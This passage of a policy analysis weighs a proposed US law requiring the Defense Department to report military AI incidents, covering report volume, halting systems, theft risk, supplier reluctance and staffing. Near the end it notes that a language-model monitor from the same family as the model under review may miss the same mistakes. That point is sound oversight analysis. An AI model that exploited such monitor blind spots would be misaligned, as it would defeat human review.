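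A duty to report "any" covered incident would also produce too many reports when a fault is common. At 5,000 labels a day, the brigade's classifier makes 600 errors. If only one in six could have led to serious harm, the brigade would have to send the official 100 reports a day about the same lorries. Crews would soon stop filing them. A better rule would require one report for each kind of failure, with a running count that the software updates automatically. The count is needed to show which problems are frequent, which the Navy could not see because it habitually discarded repeated lessons.

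### Would reporting slow the fielding of AI?

Wiley's lawyers expect that the House programme, especially its protections for people who disclose faults, could affect how quickly DOD adopts AI. This worry seems exaggerated for most reports, because the system is already in service when the failure happens and an operator needs only a minute or two to file a report with an automatic log attached.

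The worry is justified for the clause that can halt a system. If the programme had been law in February 2026, the strike on the Minab school might well have counted as a department-wide case. Central Command would then have had to show that its corrections were in place before it could keep using Maven, during the first week of a war in which it was striking hundreds of targets a day. Supporters of the clause would say that a halt is worth most at such a time, because the next day's target list could contain another wrong entry. A commander would answer that planning by hand under the same deadlines might kill more civilians, and nobody has the data to say which is right.

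A narrower halt would avoid much of the conflict. Central Command could have kept using Maven but stopped striking buildings whose files nobody had checked against recent images. The draft seems to allow this, since it leaves the choice of measures to the plan. The draft has no wartime waiver, and unless Congress adds one with conditions, DOD may get the same effect by classifying every wartime incident as a local matter.

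DOD policy holds that trustworthy systems spread faster because soldiers are willing to use them. GAO reports this reasoning without testing it. Evidence from civilian agencies offers some support. According to Fortune (2026), Brookings researchers found that low public trust had slowed AI adoption in those agencies, as had staff shortages, procurement problems and a risk-averse culture. But DOD's chatbot platform gained more than a million users in five months without a duty to report incidents, so distrust does not appear to be slowing the department's adoption much at present.

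### A central store that an enemy could steal

A database of every known weakness in a country's military AI would be very useful to its opponents. Chelsea Manning's leak of US diplomatic cables shows how easily one person can copy a classified database.

The House draft orders the Secretary to set up procedures for protecting secret and proprietary information that arrives through the protected disclosure process. For the compulsory reports, which would make up most of the collection, it only gives a general instruction to emphasise protection. Ordinary secrecy rules would still apply to those reports, but the rules have usually protected information by keeping it from colleagues as well as spies.

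A thief would learn little from the store if units sent up only the stripped counts of uses and overruled labels and kept the images. DOD could keep the most sensitive part, the unfixed vulnerabilities, in a separate file and remove each one as its correction goes out.

The Senate bill would create a second target for spies, which has received less attention. DOD would hold, in one place, each leading company's account of how it guards its models and who can access the weights. These accounts would be very useful to anyone trying to steal a model. DOD may be able to protect them, but the benefit of collecting them has to be weighed against the risk of theft. If an inspector visited each company and certified its security instead, the department would get much of the information it needs while holding far less worth stealing.

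Having no central store of incident reports is also risky. An enemy can often discover a classifier's mistakes by watching which lorries get hit. If the army's own knowledge of a fault is scattered across files, the enemy may understand the fault before most of the army's crews do.

### Companies that hold back

Wiley also predicts that suppliers may hesitate to show DOD unfinished models if every weakness becomes reportable. This is plausible, even though early access is useful to both sides. Engineers expect prototypes to have faults, and the draft covers development and testing as well as use, so on a strict reading each fault could be a covered vulnerability.

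DOD could exempt prototypes from reporting until someone relies on them for a real task. DOD would lose some information about how models fail, but most of those failures disappear before the product exists.

Once a model is in service, the argument weakens because soldiers depend on what the company is selling, though the company may still prefer not to disclose failures. The House draft does not make clear who has to report, and its protected reporting process is voluntary for contractors. If the duty falls only on DOD's staff, a supplier that knows why a model fails can wait until it is asked to explain. The Senate bill would require the largest companies to report, so the two proposals would work better together.

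DOD's leverage depends on the supplier. Firms that depend on defence contracts will accept a reporting clause. For a company with a billion civilian users, military work is a small part of the business, and DOD's dispute with Anthropic showed that both sides can walk away. Eight companies agreed in May to supply DOD's classified networks, which gives the department alternatives if one refuses the clause.

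### Reports that nobody has time to read

The hardest objection to answer is that the House draft names an official but gives that person no staff, budget or rank. CDAO is the obvious home for the job, but seven of the ten posts in its Responsible AI Division were empty. Bot Mutiny notes that in April 2026 CDAO still listed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI as unfinished.

DOD as a whole has fewer people to lend. Defense One reports that about 110,000 civilians left within a year, and that new hiring in exempted jobs reduced the net loss to just over 10 percent. Finding the right people is also hard. GAO (2023) concluded that DOD could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills.

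Agencies can also miss deadlines set by Congress. A 2026 spending law gave the testing office 60 days to report on how cuts to the office had affected its work. Defense News reported that it had not done so by May. An incident programme with the same resources might produce its annual report late and fill it with totals that nobody had examined.

A language model can group thousands of incident reports overnight and rank the groups by how fast they are growing. Three analysts could then review thirty groups instead of 10,000 reports. They would also need to read a random sample of the other reports, because a model from the same family as the one under investigation may fail to flag mistakes that it would also make.

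Software cannot do the later steps, such as calling the brigade, sending a patrol to look at a lorry, deciding which programme pays for the retraining and telling a general to stop using his system until the retraining is done. The Osprey's managers had already read their risk assessments, and the working group at Reagan National had written its proposal. If Congress adds only one provision to the House draft, giving the official a budget and a senior rank would probably do more than any change to the definitions.
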